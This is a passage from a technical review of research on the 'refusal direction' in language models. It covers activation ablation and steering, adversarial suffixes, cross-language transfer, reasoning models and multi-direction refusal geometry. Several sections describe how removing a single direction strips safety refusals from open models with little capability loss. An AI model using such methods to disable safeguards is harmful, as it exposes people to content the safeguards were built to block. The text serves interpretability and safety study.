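| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

On benchmarks other than TruthfulQA, most of the changes are too small to distinguish from noise. The clearest exception among the 13 models was Qwen 7B, whose score on maths problems fell from 48.1 to 41.8.

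Ablating the refusal direction lowered TruthfulQA scores in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues note that the benchmark covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. In their example, Llama-3 8B was asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The normal model replied that the government does not lie about this, while the ablated model called it "the eternal question" and suggested reasons for a cover-up. Challenging a false premise is different from refusing a harmful request, so if this example is typical, the direction controls more than refusal.

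*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) gives more evidence that the effect is specific, since removing the refusal direction changed the model's willingness to answer but not its knowledge. The test used WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Removing the direction left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged, but it made the model less likely to refuse when it had to answer the same kind of question in its own words.

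Ablation had a larger side effect on moral judgement in Llama-3.1-8B. Reblitz-Richardson tested models on 48 moral scenarios before and after ablation. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, a loss of seven scenarios, while removing random directions of the same size left it at about 75%. Removing only half of the refusal direction's component lowered accuracy by four scenarios without changing the refusal rate. In OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5-7B, ablation changed moral judgement no more than removing random directions did. The refusal direction in Llama-3.1 therefore seems to carry some moral content that the refusal directions in the other two models lack.

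Subtracting the vector reduces refusals about as well as ablating it, but makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. This shows up in cross-entropy loss, which is higher when a model finds a text less predictable. On harmless answers written by the normal Llama-3 8B, the loss was 0.195 for the normal model, 0.213 after ablation and 0.441 after subtraction. Ablation barely moves harmless activations because their projection on the direction is already small, while subtraction moves every activation by the same amount and takes harmless ones far outside their usual range.

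Strengthening refusal can also harm a model's general capabilities, as researchers at Microsoft found when they amplified features related to refusal in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They used sparse autoencoder features rather than a difference in means, so one can't directly compare the sizes of the two effects.

The 2024 experiment shows that someone with the weights of an open model can undo its safety training while keeping most of its abilities.

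### Does the model use the direction by itself?

Both interventions change the activations directly. Arditi and colleagues also studied a case in which only the text changed. An adversarial suffix is a string of characters, usually meaningless to people, that makes a model answer a harmful request when appended to it. The researchers found one that worked on Qwen 1.8B and added it to 128 harmful instructions. The activations at the last token pointed strongly along the refusal direction when the instructions had no suffix or a random suffix of the same length. With the adversarial suffix, they looked much like the activations for harmless instructions.

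The researchers then examined the eight attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention layers) that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the instruction, but with the adversarial suffix they attended mostly to the suffix and contributed much less to the direction. Refusal and the direction disappeared together without anyone editing an activation. This is good evidence that Qwen 1.8B uses the direction in ordinary operation, although it comes from one suffix and one small model.

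The origin of the direction is less clear. A base model, which has not yet been trained to hold conversations, only continues text and does not refuse anything. In four base models, Arditi and colleagues found that harmful instructions already produced activations along the corresponding chat model's refusal direction, while harmless ones did not. They concluded that safety training connects an existing representation to refusal instead of building a new one.

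Reblitz-Richardson reached nearly the opposite conclusion about OLMo-3. He computed a direction in the base model from the same kinds of request and compared it with the chat model's refusal direction. Their cosine similarity was 0.155, about twice what he would expect from comparable unrelated directions but still low. He describes the refusal direction as mostly a product of later training. The two results are compatible because the studies used different models and tested different things. A base model's activations can separate harmful from harmless requests along the chat model's direction even if the base model's own best separating direction points elsewhere. Still, the OLMo-3 result makes it less likely that later training generally just reuses a direction already in the base model.

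### Other languages

The original experiment used English prompts, so the direction might have depended on the wording of English refusals. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated the prompts into 13 other languages, including German, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. They tested models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families on 572 harmful requests in each language. A classifier judged the answers after they were machine-translated back into English.

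Removing a direction computed from English prompts greatly increased compliance in all 14 languages. The researchers then computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai prompts and tested them in three models. Removing any one of these eliminated nearly all refusals in the other languages in which the models normally refuse, and raised compliance to around 90% or higher. Adding the directions reduced compliance. In Gemma-2-9B, adding the English direction brought compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages.

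A direction computed from Thai prompts cannot consist of English refusal phrases, so these results suggest that the direction is more abstract than wording. The experiment shows that the direction transfers between languages, but because all the prompts were translations of the same requests, it does not show that the direction transfers between kinds of harm.

The exception was Yoruba, in which Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests without any intervention, compared with 1.9% in English. Adding the English refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B reduced compliance from 58% to 28% in Yoruba, but to zero in most other languages. The "universal" in the title therefore applies to languages in which the model already refuses reliably.

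Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions for different languages are nearly parallel, which explains why they transfer. They attribute the weaker refusals outside English to the activations of harmful and harmless prompts, which form well-separated clusters in English but overlap more in other languages. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when clusters are tight and far apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German. This explanation does not fit every language. German scored lower than Yoruba (0.32), yet the model complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German.

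### Reasoning models

Whether a standard chat model refuses is determined by the time it writes the first words of its answer. A reasoning model writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, and whether it refuses could be determined at any point in that trace. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open reasoning models. Three of them, Qwen3-8B and two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, were trained to reason by imitating a larger model. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, was trained partly through reinforcement learning, including training to reason about safety policies.

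The researchers first tested whether the trace affects refusal. They gave each model 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, generated five traces for each prompt and then five answers for each trace. Answers that followed the same trace agreed with each other much more than answers that followed different traces. For some prompts, the distilled Llama model's decision depended on the first sentence of the trace. Over 15 runs each, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1.

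Yamaguchi and colleagues computed one refusal direction from activations at the end of the prompt and another from activations during the trace. They sorted the examples by whether the model refused, not by whether the request was harmful. They then ablated each direction and tested the models on 487 new prompts, counting an average compliance score below 0.4 as a refusal.

| Model | Refusals normally | Prompt direction removed | Trace direction removed |
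|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |

These results look almost as strong as those from ordinary chat models, but many of the prompts were borderline. On 24 prompts that all four models normally refused, ablation was less reliable, with average compliance scores ranging from 0.29 to 0.89. The distilled Llama model had both the lowest score, with the prompt direction, and the highest, with the trace direction. In the other three models, the prompt direction worked slightly better than the trace direction.

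Ablation also did more damage than in the 2024 experiment. On competition mathematics, graduate-level science and other hard reasoning tests, scores usually fell by 5–30% of their original value. With the prompt direction removed, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish about 40% of its reasoning traces on the 24 prompts, often because it repeated itself endlessly or wrote gibberish. These tests require long reasoning, so small disturbances may have more time to accumulate. Refusal in these models may also share more of its representation with general reasoning. The prompt and trace directions had low cosine similarity, which is one sign that refusal may involve several directions.

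Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effect of the direction from the effect of the trace. They steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it had always refused, using a direction from the end of the prompt.

| Steering during the answer | Reasoning trace | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
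| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written while steering | 94% |
| No | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

Steering had its full effect only when the model could write a new reasoning trace. The original trace, which contained arguments for refusing, counteracted the steering. A trace from the steered run led to compliance almost half the time even with steering turned off. Part of the direction's effect therefore passes through the text the model writes and reads back. An experiment that measures only the final answer cannot separate this indirect effect from the direct effect on activations.

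Yang and colleagues studied only one model and did not test which statements in the trace made the difference. They also found that, on 50 answers they had labelled by hand, matching stock phrases identified only 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier identified 84%. The refusal score from the 2024 experiment, which also relies on stock phrases, would therefore miss most refusals by a model like this one.

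### Newer open models and closed models

Several of the open models in these experiments date from 2025, including GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3. Results vary across models and studies. In Reblitz-Richardson's main test, ablating the direction cut the refusal rate from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100% to zero in the older Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all refusals from the same Llama model. A likely reason for the difference is that they ablated the direction throughout the network, while he removed it at a single layer.

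Results for GPT-OSS-20B disagree more sharply. Reblitz-Richardson reports that no single direction removes the model's refusals. A direction from the end of the prompt reversed only 4% of them, and one averaged over the reasoning trace reversed 88% but made the output incoherent. Yamaguchi and colleagues, however, reduced refusals in the same model to a few percent of prompts.

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) did too, to a lesser extent, in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*. They subtracted a refusal vector in GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. After the subtraction, the models fully answered 65–95% of 100 harmful requests, depending on the model and system prompt. Marbut et al. counted incoherent answers as failures,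 so incoherence cannot explain this result.

The positive results carry more weight than the negative ones, because a failed search rules out only the directions it tested. A single direction can therefore probably remove most of GPT-OSS-20B's refusals. However, the incoherent output in two of the three studies suggests that removing refusals without other damage is harder in this model than in the models of 2024.

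Marbut and colleagues also tested whether individual experts hold the refusal signal. A vector computed from one expert's output achieved 78% of the full vector's effect on average when they could choose the expert from any layer, and 54% when they had to choose it from the layer where the full vector worked best. The experts that the router selected more often for harmful prompts were not reliably the ones whose vectors changed refusal. Refusal in these models is spread unevenly over many components, even though one vector can control it.

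*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares models released in 2026, such as Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B, with their predecessors and finds that removing refusals has not become uniformly harder.

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on closed models because they have no access to the activations, but developers use related methods on their own models. Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet by adding a constant along residual stream directions related to social bias and political ideology. In a system card, the safety report released with a model, Anthropic also describes suppressing a model's internal representations of being under evaluation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses another method, circuit tracing, to study the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The two steering studies show that closed models respond to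 changes along a direction, but they do not test whether one direction is necessary or sufficient for refusal.

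## Whether refusal is one direction or several

The claim that a single direction mediates refusal can mean that changing one direction is enough to turn refusal on and off, that no other direction has this effect, or that every kind of refusal depends on the same direction. The experiments by Arditi and colleagues support the first meaning but do not establish the second. They tested only safety refusals, so they don't show whether the same direction also controls refusals to predict lottery numbers or describe a missing attachment.

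A single direction can be enough to make a model refuse without being the only one that does. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue this for steering vectors in general in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Suppose that adding a vector $v$ makes a model refuse, and that adding another vector $v_0$ doesn't change the output because the later layers are insensitive to it. Then adding $v + v_0$ also makes the model refuse, although it points in a different direction. Their proof covers small changes to the activation, for which the output is roughly linear, and their experiments tested traits such as formality and politeness, not refusal.

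This makes uniqueness false in a rather uninteresting way, because $v_0$ contributes nothing to the effect of $v + v_0$. Ablation is a stricter test, because if $v$ and $v_0$ are perpendicular and equally long, ablating the direction of $v + v_0$ removes only half of an activation's component along $v$, which may not be enough to stop a refusal. It would be more surprising to find several very different directions that work both when added and when ablated.

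### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found many refusal directions. They required a refusal direction to meet two criteria. Adding more of it must make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it must make the model answer harmful requests it previously refused, without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. They searched directly for directions that meet both criteria, rather than computing a difference in means. They tested seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

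Ablating the new directions removed refusals about as well as ablating the difference in means, with smaller side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference in means lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the new direction lowered it to 56.7. Across the seven models, the new directions lowered the score by 1.8 to 4.4 points, and the loss was 40% smaller on average than with the difference in means. Some of the damage in the 2024 experiment therefore probably came from unrelated content in the difference-in-means vector. Some improvement was expected, however, because the search favoured directions that left harmless answers alone.

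The researchers then searched for whole regions of refusal directions. They started from $N$ perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ and considered every combination with weights that are not negative:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\}, \quad \text{excluding the zero vector}.$$

This region is a cone. In two dimensions, it is the quarter of the plane between two perpendicular arrows, and in three dimensions, it resembles the inside corner of a room. The weights can't be negative because adding the reverse of a refusal direction would make refusal less likely. Ideally, every direction in the cone meets both criteria.

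Wollschläger and colleagues report cones of up to five dimensions in every model, but the largest cones contain directions that meet the ablation criterion poorly. When they tested 256 random directions from each cone, ablating the weakest ones removed fewer refusals as the number of dimensions rose. The decline was faster in smaller Qwen models than in larger ones, and it was severe in Gemma 2 2B at five dimensions.

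A single refusal mechanism can produce a cone of refusal directions. Suppose harmless requests give the activation (0, 0), harmful ones give (3, 3), and later layers add the two entries and produce a refusal if the total is above 4. Adding a large enough multiple of (1, 0), (0, 1) or any positive combination of them to a harmless request's activation then produces a refusal.

| Direction ablated | Harmful activation afterwards | Total | Result |
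|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 3) | 6 | Refusal |
| (1, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 | Answer |
| (0, 1) | (3, 0) | 3 | Answer |
| (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0) | 0 | Answer |

Ablating any direction between (1, 0) and (0, 1) brings the total to 3 or less. Adding 5 times any of these directions to the harmless activation brings its total to at least 5, which causes a refusal. The whole quarter-plane is therefore a refusal cone, even though the toy model decides whether to refuse using only the total, which is proportional to the projection onto (1, 1).

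In the toy model, as in real models, directions at the edges of a cone have weaker effects. If the direction that determines the decision lies in the middle of an $N$-dimensional cone with perpendicular edges, ablating one edge direction removes only $1/N$ of the total, which is a half in two dimensions and a fifth in five. Adding an edge direction has $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the full effect, which is 71% in two dimensions and 45% in five. Ablation should therefore become unreliable sooner than addition as the cone gains dimensions. This happened in the experiments on Qwen2.5, where adding most directions still caused refusals in cones for which ablation had become unreliable. This agreement does not prove that real models compute a single total, but it means that the existence of cones doesn't rule it out.

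### Perpendicular directions that still interact

The vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are perpendicular, but this does not guarantee that each one controls a separate mechanism. Ablating one of two perpendicular directions leaves the projection on the other unchanged at that layer, but can change it at later layers.

Ablating a direction $v$ can change the later projection on another direction $r$, even when the two are perpendicular. For example, an activation might have a projection of 2 on $v$ and 1 on $r$, and the next layer might add half of the projection on $v$ to the projection on $r$. Normally, the projection on $r$ would then rise from 1 to 2. If an experimenter ablates $v$ first, the layer adds nothing and the projection on $r$ stays at 1, half its normal value.

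Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction in Gemma 2 2B. They found a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes a related case where a direction for a compliant persona suppresses refusal. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. The similarity would be close to −1 if the persona direction worked by directly cancelling the refusal direction.

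Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ satisfy it if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer considered:

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without } \mu}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without } \lambda}, \mu\big).$$

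In the numerical example, $v$ and $r$ fail this condition because ablating $v$ changes the later projection on $r$.

The researchers found several refusal directions that approximately satisfied the condition with each other and with the difference-in-means direction. Each additional direction tended to remove fewer refusals, but all had a much larger effect than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of these directions together removed more refusals than ablating one, while ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers gave no such improvement. The researchers conclude that multiple independent mechanisms drive refusal.

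That conclusion is stronger than the definition supports. Two directions can have no effect on each other and still contribute to the same later quantity. In the toy model, neither entry affects the other, and removing both lowers the total more than removing one, but both contribute to a single total. The search also enforced independence only over the first 90% of the layers, because enforcing it nearer the output constrained the model's answers too much. The experiment is good evidence that refusal has several separable inputs. One of them could be the model's representation of harm, which has its own direction. It is still unclear whether a single decision combines these inputs near the end of the network.

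The researchers also tested whether text alone could change the model's activation along one of the independent directions, since a direction that no prompt affects would reveal little about ordinary refusals. They trained adversarial suffixes to reduce this activation, and the suffixes produced harmful answers to 36% of test requests, about as many as ablating the direction did. The training also optimized the suffixes to make the model start a compliant answer, so some of their success may not have come from reducing the activation.

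### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

The cones all concern refusals of harmful requests. Joad and colleagues compared these refusals with other kinds of noncompliance. They sorted prompts from four public datasets into 11 categories. Seven concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four cover incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person.

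For each category, they computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 prompts that call for non-compliance and 32 benign ones. The cosine similarities between the directions in Gemma 2 9B were typically between 0.4 and 0.6. The categories fall into two groups, and grouping the pairs accordingly gives a more informative picture:

| Pair of directions | Average cosine | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Both about safety or content policy | 0.71 | 0.39 to 0.92 |
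| Both about requests the model can't properly fulfil | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.80 |
| One from each group | 0.42 | −0.06 to 0.72 |

Sampling noise can't explain the differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same category had average similarities above 0.95. The subject of the prompts is not a good explanation either, since politics and law came up in all 11 categories, and technology and health each came up in 10.

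### What a cosine of 0.5 means

A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. If two directions $r_1$ and $r_2$ have this similarity, then

$$r_2 = 0.5\, r_1 + 0.87\, u,$$

where $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $r_1$. The squared length of $r_2$ is 1, of which 0.25 lies along $r_1$ and 0.75 lies along $u$. Only a quarter of the squared length is shared, so it would be misleading to call the two directions nearly the same.

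A cosine of 0.5 is much larger than chance would produce, though. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 entries. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one averages zero, and by symmetry its square averages 1/4096. Its typical size is therefore $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$, or about 0.016, and 0.5 is 32 times as large. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* also reports small chance similarities in real models, with every cosine involving a random direction below 0.045 in absolute value.

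Random vectors are a poor baseline for directions that come from the same model and similar prompts. Reblitz-Richardson's baseline for comparable but unrelated directions was around 0.08, several times the figure for random vectors. More seriously, almost all of the 11 categories used benign prompts from the same pool. If $a$ and $b$ are the mean activations of two categories and $c$ is the mean of the benign prompts, the two directions point along $a - c$ and $b - c$. If the three means are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the angle between the directions is 60 degrees and the cosine is 0.5. Two categories could therefore have a cosine of 0.5 without sharing anything specific to refusal.

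Giving each kind of refusal its own control prompts avoids this problem. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One prompt asks about something that doesn't exist or that the model can't know, and another makes a comparable request that is harmful or violates someone's privacy. Each has its own control, a slightly edited version that the model can answer. The cosine between the two refusal directions was between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models, so roughly half to three-fifths of each direction's squared length lies along the other. These values come from the layer where the two directions agree best, so they somewhat overstate the overall similarity. Still, they are good evidence that different kinds of refusal share a large component that does not come from a common control set.

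### One trade-off, different wording

Directions that differ geometrically may still have the same effect on behaviour. Joad and colleagues steered every model along each of the 11 directions and measured how often it refused harmful prompts and how often it refused benign ones (over-refusal). At the highest steering strength, Gemma refused almost everything whichever direction they used, which left little room for the directions to differ in effect.

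Intermediate strengths allow a better comparison. At a strength of 30, the direction for help with crimes made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of benign ones. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person had to be twice as strong to make Gemma refuse the same share of benign prompts, and at that strength Gemma refused all of the harmful ones. The two directions offer nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing benign ones, and differ mainly in the strength they need.

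These two directions may produce a similar trade-off at different strengths because they share a component. Their cosine is 0.41, so a step of 60 along the second moves the activation about 25 along the first, close to the 30 needed with the first alone. The researchers tested only a few strengths, so the close match may be partly luck.

The directions also changed the model's reasons for refusing. When a user asked for help stealing money from an old lady, steering along the direction for incomplete requests produced a reply that the question was unclear. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced a reply that an AI can't steal, and a safety direction produced an objection that stealing is illegal and immoral. In Gemma, every reply under the direction for unsupported tasks cited the model's limited abilities. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where safety objections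 were still the most common reason even under the direction for questions that treat the model as a person.

The subjects of the prompts do not fully explain these differences in wording. The researchers rewrote the prompts used to derive a safety direction, keeping their subjects but asking for things beyond the model's abilities. After steering Gemma with the direction derived from the rewritten prompts, 26 of 50 replies to harmful prompts cited its limited abilities, compared with 6 before steering. Other rewrites had smaller effects, and two of the six did not change the replies as intended.

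The kinds of refusal differ more under ablation. The researchers removed a single safety direction from Gemma and tested it on 47 prompts per category that it normally refused. It still refused between 0% and 15% of the prompts in the seven safety categories, but between 34% and 45% in the other four. Most refusals in those four categories therefore depend on the safety direction too, but a substantial minority persist without it.

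The paper's other ablation test is harder to interpret. Directions from single categories usually reversed few refusals across a mixed set of prompts, whereas the researchers report a broad effect for a direction from all 11 categories. But in Gemma, the direction from WildGuardMix, a dataset of general safety prompts, reversed only 2.5% of safety refusals, while a direction from another sample of the same dataset reversed 96%. The choice of prompts can evidently matter more than the kind of refusal. According to the summary, the mixed direction reversed 70–87% of refusals, but the detailed results list those figures under other prompt sets. Directions from even mixes of the 11 categories averaged only 27–46% in the same models.

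### A shared core of features

To explain why different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, to break Gemma's activations into features. For each category, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on benign prompts that the model answered. They then averaged the directions of the top ten features and steered the model with that average. Refusal and over-refusal rose together, much as they had with the difference in means, while randomly chosen features had a much weaker and less regular effect.

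Joad and colleagues also compared the top 1,000 features for each category. Across the three layers they studied, any two lists from the same layer shared between 731 and 977 features. They call the features that recur in every category a reusable core. The remaining features form a tail specific to one or a few categories, such as harassment, stock tips or requests for drawings. On this account, each category's refusal direction combines the core with its own part of the tail. The core would make the directions similarly effective for steering, while the tail would cause the differences in their angles and in the wording they produce.

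The account is plausible, but the overlap probably exaggerates the size of the core. The direction for incomplete requests and the one from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, are nearly perpendicular (cosine −0.06), yet their lists at the middle layer share 849 of 1,000 features, so the overlap does not distinguish kinds of refusal very well. A sparse autoencoder activates few features on any one token, so many features far down the lists may barely differ between refused and answered prompts. The steering experiment with ten features is more convincing because it tests how the features affect the model's behavior.

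It is also hard to tell what the core features represent. GPT-4 labelled them from the prompts that activated them most strongly, and the labels changed with the dataset. It labelled one feature "Commissioned public-harm communications" on the combined data, but gave the same feature a label about unsupported kinds of media on a dataset of non-compliance. The feature may represent something general about requests that the model should decline, or the labels may depend too much on the examples GPT-4 saw.

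### How far the single-direction view survives

A defender of the single-direction view can accept the evidence for cones, independent directions and 11 kinds of non-compliance. The 2024 result was only an existence proof, so finding more directions does not refute it. The defender can also argue that all these directions may work by changing the same later quantity, as in the toy model. If so, one well-chosen direction should control refusal about as well as several together.

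*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) tests this prediction in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. It defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both cause and suppress the behaviour, with little further improvement from adding more. It compares sets of one, two, three and five directions and counts incoherent answers as failures.

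One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests in both models, and adding more brought little improvement. That direction isn't unique, since different ways of computing it gave distinct vectors that worked about equally well. The defender is therefore right that one direction is enough to control safety refusals.

The reply does not hold for all refusals. The researchers also told the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Ablating the safety direction did little to stop these refusals. The researchers then computed new directions by contrasting refusing and helpful responses to harmless questions, but ablating even five of them did not reliably stop the refusals. Llama kept refusing, while Qwen refused less often but many of its answers became incoherent.

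The failure with five directions is weaker evidence than the failure of the safety direction. Wang, Miehling and colleagues computed the new directions from the text of completed replies, but computed the safety directions from prompts, before the model had written anything. A direction taken from completed refusals may represent how a refusal reads more than what causes it, so a better single direction for these refusals could still exist. But it would have to differ from the safety direction, because ablating the safety direction left most of these refusals in place.

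## Separating the judgement of harm from the decision to refuse

A direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts could represent harm, refusal or both, because the two usually occur together. Suppose an activation has two entries, where the first is 1 if the request is harmful and the second is 1 if the model is about to refuse. A refused harmful request gives (1, 1) and an answered harmless one gives (0, 0). The difference in means is (1, 1), which doesn't separate harm from refusal.

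The model's mistakes are more informative. A harmful request that the model answers gives (1, 0), and a harmless request that it refuses gives (0, 1). In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of mistake to separate harm from refusal in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models.

### Two tokens and four kinds of request

Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template that follows it. Both activations can reflect the whole request. But the researchers had noticed that models refused far less often without the template tokens after the instruction, which suggested that the decision to refuse forms at those tokens.

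At each position and layer, they averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones. They then tested which average the mistakes were closer to. One version of the score for an activation $x$ is

$$s(x) = \cos\big(x, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(x, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}}\big).$$

If activations group by harmfulness, harmful requests that the model answered should score high and harmless ones that it refused should score low. If activations group by whether the model refused, the scores should be reversed.

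The mistakes grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and by behaviour at the last token of the template. The researchers also tried neighbouring tokens, but the last token of the instruction was the only one where both kinds of mistake fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in every model.

Zhao and colleagues point out a weakness in this evidence. A model might refuse a harmless request because it wrongly judges the request to be harmful. The activation at the end of the template could then represent the model's judgement of harm, and the requests would still group by behaviour. The model might also have revised its first judgement by this later token. To rule out this explanation, the researchers had to change the activations and observe the effect.

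### The reply inversion test

The harmfulness direction is the mean activation for harmful requests minus the mean for harmless ones, both taken at the last token of the instruction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. But adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request makes the model refuse, so a refusal alone does not show whether the model's judgement has changed.

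The reply inversion test solves this by making the two explanations predict opposite answers. The prompt describes what a user wants to do, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "Certainly" is a typical start to a helpful reply, but here it means that the request is harmful. "No" resembles a refusal, but here it means that the request is safe. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the test with a cake and a bomb:

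| Request and normal answer | Intervention | Answer if judgement changes | Answer if only the push to refuse changes | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake: "No" | Add harmfulness direction | "Certainly" | "No" | "Certainly" |
| Make a cake: "No" | Add refusal direction | "Certainly" | "No" | "No" |
| Make a bomb: "Certainly" | Subtract harmfulness direction | "No" | "Certainly" | "No" |
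| Make a bomb: "Certainly" | Add refusal direction | "Certainly" | "No" | "No" |

In both examples, the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement, while the refusal direction pushes it towards refusal. The bomb example is the better test of the refusal direction because the model would have answered "No" to the cake example anyway, even if the vector did nothing. With the bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to one that, taken literally, calls the request safe. A vector that made the request seem more harmful should have reinforced "Certainly".

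On LessWrong, a commenter called jamies objected that "No" is an answer to the question, whereas a true refusal would decline to answer it, so a direction that mostly produces "No" when added may not control refusal at all. The researchers replied that they named the direction for its effect, which is to make the model produce words that express refusal in the given context. They accepted that this may be shallower than a decision to decline, and said it was an open question whether models represent declining as a concept. They expected that without the two prescribed answers, the model would sometimes decline and sometimes still say something like "No".

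The objection is a good one, but it applies more to the refusal direction than to the harmfulness direction, whose effect on the answer is the main result. It also doesn't undermine the earlier experiments, in which models declined ordinary requests when the refusal direction was added. Llama-3 8B could still repeat a refusal sentence after the refusal direction was ablated, so the model doesn't need that direction to produce the words. Adding it may still make them more likely when the prompt offers "No" as an answer.

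When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test on newer models, adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of judgements in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But when he compared it with a random direction of the same length in Llama, the harmfulness direction reversed none and pushed the answers slightly towards "safe". He therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone.

### How far apart the directions are

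The low cosine similarity in Llama 2 was measured between directions from two different tokens, so it may partly reflect the difference in position rather than in concept. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from later in the text, but 0.977 when he computed both at the end of the instruction. He warns that the second figure is not very informative, because the two sets of contrasting prompts overlapped. In the reasoning trace, where the directions were less entangled, the cosine was 0.49 after standardisation. The two directions are therefore nearly perpendicular only for particular choices of token.

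The similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computed both directions in Llama-3.1-8B from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, changing only the token position. The directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27. The paper also computed a direction for each concept from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies. At layer 27, the prompt and reply directions for the same concept were aligned, while those for different concepts were nearly perpendicular. Token position alone can't easily explain this pattern, so it is better evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate concepts than a single low cosine.

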